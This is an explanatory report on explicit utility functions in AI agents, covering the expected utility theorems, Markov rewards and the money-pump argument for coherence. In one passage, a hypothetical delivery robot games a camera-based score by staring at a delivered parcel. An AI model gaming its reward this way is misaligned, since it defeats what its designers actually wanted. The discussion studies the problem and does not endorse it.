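# Predictability and coherence of AI agents with explicit utility functions

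## What an explicit utility function is, and what "predictable" and "coherent" mean

In decision theory, a utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent prefers. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. Thoma's *Decision Theory* traces the idea of utility to gambling. In letters of 1654, Pascal and Fermat judged a bet by its possible winnings, each weighted by its probability. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed weighting utility instead of money, partly because the same sum means less to someone who is already rich. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms, or conditions on an agent's preferences, and proved that any agent whose preferences meet them chooses as though maximising average utility.

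Researchers in artificial intelligence later used the theory to design machines. An explicit utility function is one that a programmer writes into a machine as a component. Each time the machine makes a choice, it can use the function to pick the action with the highest expected score. It is reasonable, but vague, to expect such a machine to behave more steadily and surprise people less than a machine without one, since a machine can be steady in one way and surprising in another.

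### How an expected utility maximiser works

An expected utility maximiser has four parts. It has a model of the world, which lists the outcomes that each action could lead to, and a probability for each of those outcomes. It has a utility function, which scores them. And it has a search procedure, which goes through the available actions and returns the one with the highest expected utility: the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, for an action a with possible outcomes o1, o2 and so on,

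EU(a) = P(o1 | a) · u(o1) + P(o2 | a) · u(o2) + …

where P(o1 | a) is the probability of o1 if the agent does a, and u(o1) is the utility of o1.

Suppose a delivery robot's utility function assigns 10 to a parcel delivered on time, 6 to a late parcel and 0 to a broken one. On the fast route, the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.85 and breaks otherwise, so the expected utility is 0.85 · 10 + 0.15 · 0 = 8.5. On the slow route, the parcel always arrives late, so the expected utility is 6. The robot takes the fast route because its expected utility is higher.

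Decision theorists give such scores a meaning through lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits the method to Frank Ramsey and then to von Neumann and Morgenstern. On a scale from 0 (broken) to 10 (on time), a score of 6 for "late" means that the robot is indifferent between a certain late delivery and a lottery with a 60% chance of on time and a 40% chance of broken. The 6 therefore conveys more than the ranking of the three outcomes. The fast route is a lottery over the same two outcomes with an 85% chance of on time, so the robot prefers it to a certain late delivery. The scale is arbitrary, so multiplying every score by ten or adding three to each changes none of the robot's choices.

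In *12.2 One-Off Decisions*, on artint.info, David Poole and Alan Mackworth work through a richer case from their AI textbook. Their robot may slip and fall down the stairs, with probability 0.2 on the short way and 0.01 on the long way. It can also wear pads, which add weight but soften a fall. On a scale of 0 to 100, the expected utilities of its four plans are 83 for the short way with pads, 80.6 for the short way without pads, 79.2 for the long way without pads and 74.55 for the long way with pads. The robot therefore wears pads and takes the short way. Comparing four plans is easy, but a chess program faces too many continuations to check them all and has to cut its search short, so a real program usually only approximates a "maximiser".

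### Written, learned and as-if utility functions

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored board positions with a formula based on piece counts and positional rules of thumb. This formula was an explicit function in the full sense because people wrote it and the program used it at every move.

In other systems, the program still consults a scoring component, but its contents were fitted to data by a learning algorithm rather than written by a person. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo judged positions with a neural network that had learned to estimate who was winning. The architecture is much the same as Deep Blue's, and an engineer can still point to the part that does the scoring. But that part is hard to interpret because it consists of a very large number of fitted parameters.

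An observer finds an as-if utility function by looking for one that would account for an agent's choices, and the function need not exist inside the agent. Philosophers have long argued over how much such a function reveals. Thoma distinguishes realists, who take utility to be a real psychological quantity such as strength of desire, from constructivists, who take it to be only a convenient summary of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* say that the utilities an observer derives need not match the agent's actual desires, but add that a match may still be the best explanation of the agent's behaviour. A commenter on the forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argues that an agent can act as if it first formed beliefs and then picked the best option without having separate parts for the two jobs. Some utility function will fit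 any behaviour, so finding one that fits proves little about what is inside the agent.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score, spans these cases. The designers write the reward function that produces the score, but in much of reinforcement learning that function is used during training to produce a policy, a rule for what the agent does in each situation. The finished policy can run without the reward function, and any utility function that people then ascribe to it is of the as-if kind. An agent that plans by simulating possible futures and scoring each one before it acts does use a function to choose, very often a learned one.

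Language models mostly belong with the as-if cases. Developers train them to predict text and then to give answers that score well, often according to a second model fitted to human ratings. The finished model usually writes its answers without using any score, so researchers have to infer its preferences, and the inference depends on assumptions about everything else in the agent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a utility function to models' choices over several rounds with a partner. It separates the utility of an outcome from the value of an action, which also depends on what the partner will do next. The same preferences can therefore produce different choices when the model's expectations differ, and a researcher who misjudges those expectations will also infer the wrong preferences.

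One remedy is to measure beliefs separately. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does this in a grid world described in text. It estimates an agent's beliefs from the agent's internal activations and its own reports, and infers its preferences from its behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) instead allows for agents that only nearly maximise utility, for example by adding a random amount to the utility of each action, because exact maximisation may be too strict a model.

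### Three meanings of "predictable"

People who call an agent predictable may mean that it makes the same choice however the problem is worded, which this report calls consistent choice. For example, the delivery robot should compute 8.5 whether it is told that 15 parcels in 100 break on the fast route or that 85 in 100 arrive whole. People may instead mean that an observer can foresee the agent's next action, or that an observer can foresee the final result.

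It is often possible to predict an agent's action without being able to predict the outcome, and the reverse. Anyone who has the delivery robot's numbers can predict its action with certainty, but not whether a particular parcel will survive. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the reverse case, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can be confident of arriving, because the friend wants to get there and drives well enough to do it. Similarly, a weak chess player cannot predict Kasparov's moves but can still expect him to win.

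*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on reasoning about programs more capable than oneself, makes this more precise with a thought experiment. Suppose you write down your best probabilities for each of Deep Blue's moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but your forecast of who wins is very different. So your knowledge of Deep Blue's result does not come from your forecasts of its moves. The article adds that the effect can disappear in very simple settings where the observer already knows the best play, as with the delivery robot.

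Predicting an agent's behavior from its goal requires knowing the goal, and that knowledge is only as reliable as the engineering behind the agent. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists "predictability through design competence" among the ways to anticipate a very capable machine: if its designers manage to make it stably pursue the goal they chose, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. A result can also be predictable without a utility function. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that a thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable indefinitely, even though nobody can forecast the weather and visitors that determine when the heating switches on.

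Predicting what a system will do includes predicting when it will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) imagines six self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One has trouble mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so their owners know when not to use them. For two of the others, the failures follow no simple pattern. The paper argues that for many systems it makes more sense to predict success or safety than the full behaviour, since people often want outputs they could not have produced themselves. In interviews with two groups of 20 online workers for *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), some participants associated a little unpredictability with a better or more powerful system.

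Measurements on current systems show a similar separation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 language models as agents on two sets of tasks, general assistance and customer service, repeating each task five times. Across repetitions the agents picked similar kinds of action but put them in different orders. Most coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, yet they varied a good deal in how well they coped with a mere rewording of the instructions. Repeatability of this kind is not quite foreseeability, but it sets a ceiling on it, since nobody can reliably foresee the steps of a system that does not repeat them. (What Rabanser and colleagues themselves call predictability is something else again, namely whether an agent's stated confidence matches its rate of success.)

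Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds.

### What coherence does and does not imply

An agent has coherent preferences when they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which forbid circular preferences, among other things. A robot that prefers the fast route to the slow one, the slow one to staying put, and staying put to the fast one is incoherent. The theory leaves the content of preferences open and, in Thoma's words, "merely rules out certain combinations of preferences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise calls it a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate.

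So a coherent agent can have terrible goals. If the delivery robot's utility function gave 10 for a broken parcel and 0 for anything else, the robot would be just as coherent as before. It would even take the same fast route, but now because 15 in 100 parcels break on it, which gives that route an expected utility of 1.5, compared with 0 for the slow one. Bostrom defends the general claim, called the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want.

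Coherence does not make actions predictable either. If a late parcel scores 9 instead of 6, the robot takes the slow route and is still coherent. To predict its route, an observer needs to know enough of its utilities and probabilities, not just that it is coherent. Even knowing the goal may not be enough if the observer cannot work out the best move, as in the Kasparov example.

The link to consistent choice is closer but incomplete. A robot that misreads "15 in 100 break" as an even chance of breakage will calculate an expected utility of 5 for the fast route and take the slow one. It is still maximising expected utility, given what it believes. Coherence constrains how an agent treats options it regards as the same, but the agent may not recognise two wordings of one problem as the same. Thoma describes a related worry among philosophers that any circle of preferences disappears if "a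 when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" count as different outcomes. John Broome responds by also requiring a rational agent to be indifferent between outcomes whose differences give no reason for a preference.

### The case for writing the function down, and the main objection

An explicit utility function guarantees neither good goals nor foreseeable actions. The best reason to want one is that people can read it and argue about it, as they can with the robot's three scores. A customer who ships glass might say that a broken parcel is far worse than 0, and the company can immediately check whether that matters. With the other scores fixed, the robot switches to the slow route only if a broken parcel scores below about −16.7. This is sensitivity analysis, which measures how far a number would have to move before the decision changed. It often shows that a heated disagreement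 makes no practical difference.

They can also change the function and the agent's beliefs separately. If the fast route deteriorates until 45% of parcels break, the robot updates one probability, calculates an expected utility of 5.5 for that route and slows down, without changing its utilities. If the company starts carrying medicines, it lowers the score for "late" without changing the map. A trained policy doesn't allow this separation, because its beliefs and preferences are mixed together in the same parameters and retraining to change one may shift the other.

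Poole and Mackworth, on artint.info, take the argument furthest for public decisions. Several countries allocate health care by the quality-adjusted life year, which gives a year of healthy life a utility of 1 and death 0, and compare treatments by cost per such year. One objection to this controversial measure is that most sighted people would give a year of blindness a low score, which implies that blind people's lives are worth less. Critics can make this objection because the score is explicit. Officials who refuse to weigh money against children's lives when they decide whether to earthquake-proof a school still make that trade-off, and they tend to undervalue the children. Automated systems will also act on somebody's utilities, whether or not anyone has discussed them.

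The main objection is that nobody can write the function for complex goals in the real world. Suppose the designers want the robot to "serve customers well" and try to score what its camera sees. If a parcel on a doorstep earns points, the robot scores best by standing and looking at it, and loses points when it turns to fetch the next one. A new camera could also break the scoring. If the designers instead score the robot's internal model of the world, which tracks parcels out of view, they have to know how the robot represents parcels, doorsteps and satisfied customers. If the robot learns those representations itself, the written function may stop referring to anything once the robot learns better ones. Chess and Go do not have this problem because their rules define both the possible positions and what counts as a win.

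This argument shows difficulty, not impossibility, but it is hard to answer for open-ended tasks. On this view, designers will have to let the agent learn its utility function from examples that people have scored. The learned function can remain a separate component, and people can correct it with more examples, but they can no longer read it. It may also be wrong where there were few examples, which is a serious problem when a search procedure is looking for high scores. The case for explicit utilities is therefore strongest where people have already agreed on a short list of outcomes, as with parcels or hospital budgets, and it weakens as the goal becomes harder to specify.

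## What the expected utility theorems prove

The delivery robot's designers chose its scores of 10, 6 and 0. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead started from an agent's preferences between lotteries. They proved that if those preferences meet four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Leonard Savage later showed how to derive an agent's probabilities from its preferences too. Abraham Wald reached a related result by asking which plans can't be improved in one situation without doing worse in another.

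### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Write A ≿ B for "the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B", and A ~ B for indifference, which means that both A ≿ B and B ≿ A. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four axioms as follows:

- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and ties are allowed.
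- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. The agent's preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same thing into both lotteries, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking alone.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p. There is a break-even point at which a gamble between the better and the worse lottery is just as good as the middle one.

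The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≿ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B.

Completeness rules out preferential gaps, in which an agent has no preference between two options and still has none after one of them is slightly improved. For example, someone torn between two careers may still be torn after one employer adds a little to the salary. Completeness is therefore not trivial, even though an agent always has to do something, because an agent that picks arbitrarily may have a preferential gap rather than be indifferent.

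Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Suppose a robot prefers an on-time delivery to a late one, but would not accept even the smallest probability of injuring a pedestrian to be on time. Then no gamble between "on time" and "injury" is exactly as good as "late", so no ordinary utility function fits the robot.

Independence has historically met the most scepticism of the four axioms. A delivery robot could violate it by scoring each lottery as its average utility minus its variance, with on time worth 1, late 0.6 and broken 0. A gamble with an 80% chance of on time and a 20% chance of broken scores 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64, so the robot prefers it to a certain late delivery at 0.6. If both options also carry a 50% chance that the parcel breaks before the robot sets out, the gamble drops to 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16 and the late delivery to 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21. The robot's preference reverses, which violates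 independence. The robot always follows an explicit formula and satisfies the other three axioms, but it does not maximise expected utility.

### Building the scale

The proof shows how to construct the utility function. Completeness and transitivity let us rank the outcomes. We then give the best outcome ("on time" for the robot) a utility of 1 and the worst ("broken") a utility of 0.

The next step is to find the break-even point for each outcome in between. By continuity, for some probability q, the robot is indifferent between a delivery that is certain to be late and a lottery with probability q of "on time" and 1 − q of "broken". If q is 0.6, "late" gets a utility of 0.6.

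By independence, replacing "late" with that lottery in any mixture gives a mixture the robot considers equally good. Every mixture of the three outcomes therefore reduces to a lottery between "on time" and "broken", in which the chance of "on time" equals the mixture's expected utility. Independence also implies that the robot prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it ranks all mixtures by expected utility.

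A mixture with a 25% chance of on time, a 50% chance of late and a 25% chance of broken has an expected utility of 0.25 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.55. A mixture with a 90% chance of late and a 10% chance of broken has an expected utility of 0.54. An observer can therefore predict that the robot will choose the first, although the two are very close and the robot may never have faced either before. The observer needs only the ranking of the three outcomes and one break-even point. With twenty outcomes, eighteen break-even points would be enough to predict the choice between any two mixtures, if the axioms hold and the observer knows the probabilities.

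The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Suppose another function v represents the same preferences. It has to respect the same break-even points, so v(late) = 0.6 · v(on time) + 0.4 · v(broken), and similarly for any other outcome x. Rearranging gives

v(x) = [v(on time) − v(broken)] · u(x) + v(broken).

The bracket is positive because the robot prefers on time to broken. So v is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, which mathematicians call a positive linear transformation. The designers' scores of 10, 6 and 0 are u multiplied by ten. Adding 3 to each score changes the ratio of "late" to "on time" but none of the robot's choices, so it is meaningless to say that a late delivery is 60% as good as an on-time one. Under any positive linear transformation, "late" stays 60% of the way from "broken" to "on time".

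Changing an agent's utilities can change its choice even if the outcomes stay in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who expects rain with probability 0.6. Staying dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10, carrying one 5 and getting wet 0, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the three utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. A designer who only ranks the outcomes therefore leaves the agent's choice undetermined.

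### What a programmed maximiser gets from the theorem

The easy direction of the theorem is the useful one for an agent with an explicit utility function. If a program computes expected utilities exactly and always picks the option with the highest, its preferences satisfy the axioms automatically, so its designers don't have to test them for coherence. The preferences are complete because any two numbers can be compared, and transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive. They satisfy independence because mixing the same lottery C into both A and B multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p, the positive probability of getting A or B rather than C, so the sign stays the same. They satisfy continuity because, if B ranks between A and C, a mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B when the probability of A is (EU(B) − EU(C)) / (EU(A) − EU(C)), or any probability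 if A and C are equally good.

The hard half, deriving a utility function from the axioms, matters more to someone observing an agent that was not programmed with one. Even then, it proves only that a suitable function exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Lyle Zynda and others that an observer who can describe an agent as an expected utility maximiser can also describe it as having beliefs that break the laws of probability and maximising something else. The observer cannot tell from the agent's choices alone which description is true, but an engineer can tell by reading the code of a programmed maximiser.

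None of this holds for a program that only approximates the maximum. Suppose that, to save time, the robot treats any difference in breakage risk below one percentage point as zero. Each notch on its speed dial saves a minute and adds half a percentage point of risk, so the robot always prefers the faster of two neighbouring notches. But forty notches add 20 points of risk, and when the robot compares the top of the dial directly with the bottom, it may well prefer the bottom. If it does, its preferences run in a circle, even though nothing is wrong with its utility function. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a person in the same position, who accepts $10,000 for each imperceptible increase in an electric shock and ends up in agony that no sum would justify.

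Ignoring unlikely outcomes is another common shortcut, and it breaks independence. A robot that drops any outcome with a probability below 1% will be indifferent between a certain on-time delivery and one with a 0.5% risk of breakage, although it strongly prefers an intact parcel to a broken one. Estimating expected utilities by random simulation can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Such errors may be too small to matter, but engineers have to measure them because the theorem puts no limit on them.

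A hard limit on risk can make an agent abandon its own plan, even when its arithmetic is exact. Suppose the company tells the robot to maximise its chance of arriving on time while keeping the chance of breakage to 10% or less. The fast route breaks 15% of parcels, so the robot prefers the slow one. Now suppose a coin toss will first decide whether a colleague takes the parcel, in which case it is certain to arrive intact and on time. Planning to take the fast route if the colleague doesn't go carries only a 7.5% risk overall, so the robot prefers that plan. But if the coin leaves the parcel with the robot, it faces the original choice and prefers the slow route again. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that goals of this form can violate both independence and continuity. A designer who wants the theorem's guarantee has to give breakage a low score instead of limiting its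 probability.

### Savage's theorem and small worlds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. That is reasonable for roulette, but a delivery robot isn't given the probability that a particular street is icy. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone.

Savage separates states of the world, which the agent doesn't control, from outcomes, which it cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. When the agent can bet on either of two events for the same prize, its choice shows which event it thinks is more likely. If the robot prefers "on time if the street is dry, broken otherwise" to "on time if the lift works, broken otherwise", it considers a dry street more likely than a working lift.

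Savage's axioms require these comparisons to be consistent. Preferences between acts must be complete and transitive. If two acts give the same outcome in some states, the agent must compare them by the remaining states only. This condition, called the sure-thing principle, serves as the independence axiom. The agent's ranking of outcomes must not depend on the state, and the event it would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. The agent can't be indifferent between all options. For any given preference, it must also be possible to divide the world into events so unlikely that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not overturn the preference. Savage derived from these conditions a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to a positive linear transformation.

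Savage's conclusion is much stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and it needs stronger assumptions about what the agent can choose between. For every outcome, there must be a constant act, which produces that outcome in every state. A delivery robot, for example, would need preferences about an act that delivers a parcel on time even in the state where the parcel has already burned. R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected in 1965 that such acts are implausible. Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey avoided them with a theorem about preferences between propositions, but it allows two sets of probabilities to fit the same preferences even when they differ on which of two events is more likely. An observer who wants to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices therefore needs something like Savage's assumptions, or separate evidence about the beliefs.

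Savage also restricted the theory to what he called small worlds. Ken Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the idea with two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, because you can work out in advance what you would do in every state, whereas in a large world you can't cross some bridges until you come to them, meaning that some decisions can't be worked out in advance.

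In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé applies this restriction to AI. Naudé argues that expected utility theory underlies modern AI and confines it to small worlds, and counts the settings of chatbots and search engines among them. Worries about whether such systems share human values may therefore be less urgent, and people might do better to treat the remaining problems as ordinary safety issues.

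Savage's conditions limit what he proved, but people can still run a program that computes expected utilities when those conditions don't hold. If a robot's model has no state for a street closed by a marathon, the robot will still compute an expected utility for that street and set off down it. Its choices may remain coherent within the model, but they won't be good.

A program can also do well without meeting Savage's conditions in practice. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess even though it could not work out every consequence of a move before choosing it.

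Chatbots are the weakest of Naudé's examples. During training, a language model predicts which piece of text from a fixed list comes next, which is a kind of small world. Once the model is in use, people can type anything, and nobody has listed the consequences of its answers. Most finished models also lack an explicit utility function, so expected utility theory describes their training better than their behaviour.

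A wrong utility function can still cause harm in a small world. A robot that assigns a utility of 10 to a broken parcel will break parcels even in a world with three outcomes and two routes.

Completeness, transitivity and continuity are not sufficient for expected utility maximisation, though Naudé also lists them as sufficient. The robot that subtracts the variance satisfies all three without maximising expected utility. Independence is the axiom that forces an agent to judge a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes.

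### Wald's complete class theorem

Wald studied the decisions statisticians make from data when they don't know the true state of the world. A decision rule assigns an action to each possible observation. Its risk in a given state is its average loss in that state. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

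Suppose the fast route is either dry or wet. If it is dry, 5% of parcels break, and if it is wet, 75% do. Measuring loss as the shortfall from a utility of 1, the fast route has a loss of 0.05 when dry and 0.75 when wet, while the slow route always has a loss of 0.4. The robot has a sensor that reads "dry" or "wet" and is right 80% of the time. It could follow four rules:

| Rule | Risk if dry | Risk if wet |
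|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Fast only if the sensor reads "dry" | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Always slow | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fast only if the sensor reads "wet" | 0.33 | 0.68 |

Doing the opposite of what the sensor indicates is worse in both states than trusting it, so that rule is inadmissible and no probability makes it best. The other three rules are admissible, and each minimises expected loss for some probability that the route is dry. Always going fast is best when that probability is above 0.8, trusting the sensor is best between 0.2 and 0.8, and always going slow is best below 0.2.

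Wald's theorem generalises this. Duanmu and Roy (2016) give the simplest version in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. With finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states. Conversely, any rule that minimises expected loss for probabilities that are all above zero is admissible.

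Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) explain the reason geometrically in *Bayes with No Shame*. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks in the different states. Choosing between rules at random fills in the space between the points, so the set is convex. Admissible rules lie on its lower boundary. A straight line can be drawn through any point on that boundary without cutting into the set, and the line's slope gives the probabilities for which the rule at that point is best.

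The result can expose flaws in sensible-looking rules. If S parcels out of n have broken, the obvious forecast for the next one is S/n. After ten parcels without a breakage, that forecast is zero, and under logarithmic loss the forecaster suffers an infinite loss if the next parcel breaks. Polson and Zantedeschi show that the forecast (S + ½)/(n + 1), which gives about 4.5% here, does better for every true breakage rate strictly between zero and one. They also prove that a system's forecasts can meet this standard while other components, such as an error monitor, fail their separate standards.

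With infinitely many states, an admissible rule might not minimise expected loss for any ordinary set of probabilities. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) proves a version of the result that holds when the set of states is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), risk varies continuously with the state, and the set of achievable risks includes its lower boundary.

Wald's theorem, the only one of the three that mentions dominated rules, assumes a loss function and derives probabilities. It therefore doesn't prove that any agent that avoids dominated rules must have a utility function.

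| Theorem | What it takes as given | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences between lotteries with known probabilities | Completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity | A utility function, unique up to a positive linear transformation |
| Savage | Preferences between acts | Savage's axioms, with a full list of states and a very rich set of acts | One probability function, and a utility function as above |
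| Complete class | States, possible data and a loss function | Finitely many states and finite losses, or technical substitutes | Every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some probabilities |

Whether a capable agent would have to satisfy the axioms in the first place is a separate question, which none of these theorems answers.

### Agents that act over time

A utility function can score an entire history, such as everything the robot does in a day. Engineers who use reinforcement learning usually write a reward for each step, which is more limited, and have the agent maximise the total. The reward is Markov if it depends only on the current step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that such totals can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes.

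*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) identifies simple tasks that no Markov reward can express, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the agent's state is just its position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a short proof. Suppose that always going north and always going east both earn the maximum reward from every square. Then north and east are both optimal moves in every square, so a robot that zigzags between them also earns the maximum, even though it changes direction. Similarly, no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal strategy, because always playing rock would score just as well.

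Abel and colleagues found tasks with no suitable reward in nearly all the settings they tested. For each setting, they generated 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. The share of tasks without a suitable reward rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also devised an efficient algorithm that, given a task and a finite environment, either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. But the algorithm requires a description of the environment, and a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having a single reward that works in both.

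Bowling and colleagues identified the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can represent an agent's preferences. They applied the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to lotteries over histories. Those axioms alone allow a reward for each step, equal to the amount the step raises the utility of the history so far, but computing that reward may require remembering the entire history. To get a Markov reward, they added a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

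The idea is that putting the same step t in front of two futures, A and B, may shrink the difference between them but must not otherwise change how they compare. In terms of utility,

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. If γ(t) is 1 and t is a stop to recharge, the robot may not care which of two equally likely futures has the stop added to it. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom purely in terms of preferences between lotteries, so it does not presuppose a utility function. They proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ give

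u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step t and later history h. They also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

The same-direction task violates the fifth axiom. The robot prefers to continue north after a step north and east after a step east, so changing the earlier step reverses its ranking of the same two futures. A discount can't reverse a ranking, because multiplying a difference in value by a number between 0 and 1 never changes its sign.

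Much of the related work concerns the discount. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) showed that if preferences ignore the past, they lead to a reward for each step and a multiplier on everything later. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition. Silviu Pitis's *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) allows multipliers above 1. In one example, an agent earns 25 for each step along a high path and multiplies the value of what follows by 1.2, but half the time it slips onto a lower path worth 80. The plan's value is still finite, at 182.5. Most engineers use one fixed discount for every step, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth axiom to that narrower case.

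Designers can often get around the limits of Markov reward by including the relevant part of the past in the agent's state. If the robot records the direction of its first move, designers can reward it for each later move in the same direction. But they have to know beforehand which parts of the past matter, and each extra thing the robot records gives it more states to learn about.

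## The argument that incoherent agents can be exploited

The theorems describe agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but they don't show that an agent loses anything by violating them. A well-known argument in AI safety is meant to show that it does. Its first premise is that if an agent doesn't act as an expected utility maximiser, somebody could offer it a series of trades that it would accept one at a time but that together would leave it worse off for certain. Its second premise is that advanced agents will avoid sure losses. The conclusion is that they will act as expected utility maximisers, whether or not anyone designed them to.

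If this is right, agents become coherent as they become competent. Writing an explicit utility function into an agent would then only make it coherent sooner.

### Omohundro's vulnerabilities

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who asked in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) whether people could predict a system that keeps rewriting its own code, since someone who understands today's version may not understand the next one. He argued that such systems would become more alike, because self-improvement would push them all towards the rational agent of economics, which has a utility function and a separate set of probabilities.

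In a talk with the same title, Omohundro (2007) conceded that a system that developed in some complicated way has no particular reason to obey a list of axioms. It is more convincing to show that violating them harms the system, so Omohundro recast the axioms in terms of vulnerabilities, meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, using up time and petrol. Omohundro also recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours and came back every day for a month.

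The bird's ancestors had never met shiny bumpers, so evolution had not removed its weakness. Natural selection and market competition remove only the weaknesses that something is currently exploiting. Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a machine that can inspect its own code would also look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and would remove them if doing so took few enough resources.

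In another talk, Omohundro (2007) went further by predicting that advanced systems would want an explicit utility function. Storing preferences as numbers takes few resources and rules out circular preferences. Designers should therefore choose the function themselves, or the system will choose one for them.

### Pumping money from an agent

The best-known version of the argument is Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). It relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept.

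Suppose a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays one cent to have pineapple instead. A waiter then offers to replace the pineapple with onion, and then the onion with mushroom, both for free. The diner accepts both offers and ends up with the original slice, one cent poorer. If the waiter charged a cent for every swap, a diner with $10 could complete this cycle 333 times and have one cent left.

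This pump works only on a short-sighted diner. A diner who knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards from the last one (backward induction). At the last offer, the diner would swap onion for mushroom. Accepting onion therefore means ending up with mushroom, and the diner prefers pineapple to mushroom. So the diner pays one cent for the pineapple, refuses the onion and ends up with a better slice. Pumping an agent with foresight takes a more elaborate series of offers.

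An agent can follow a dominated strategy even when nobody is exploiting it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. The administrator can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If the hospital could use ten such machines, buying the liver would save 29 fewer people. An administrator who never wastes lives in this way must behave as though a life had a consistent price, apart from complications when an option is too big for the remaining budget. The administrator need not have any price in mind, so the argument shows only that they act as if they had a utility function.

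The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants several things. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges would justify all her trades.

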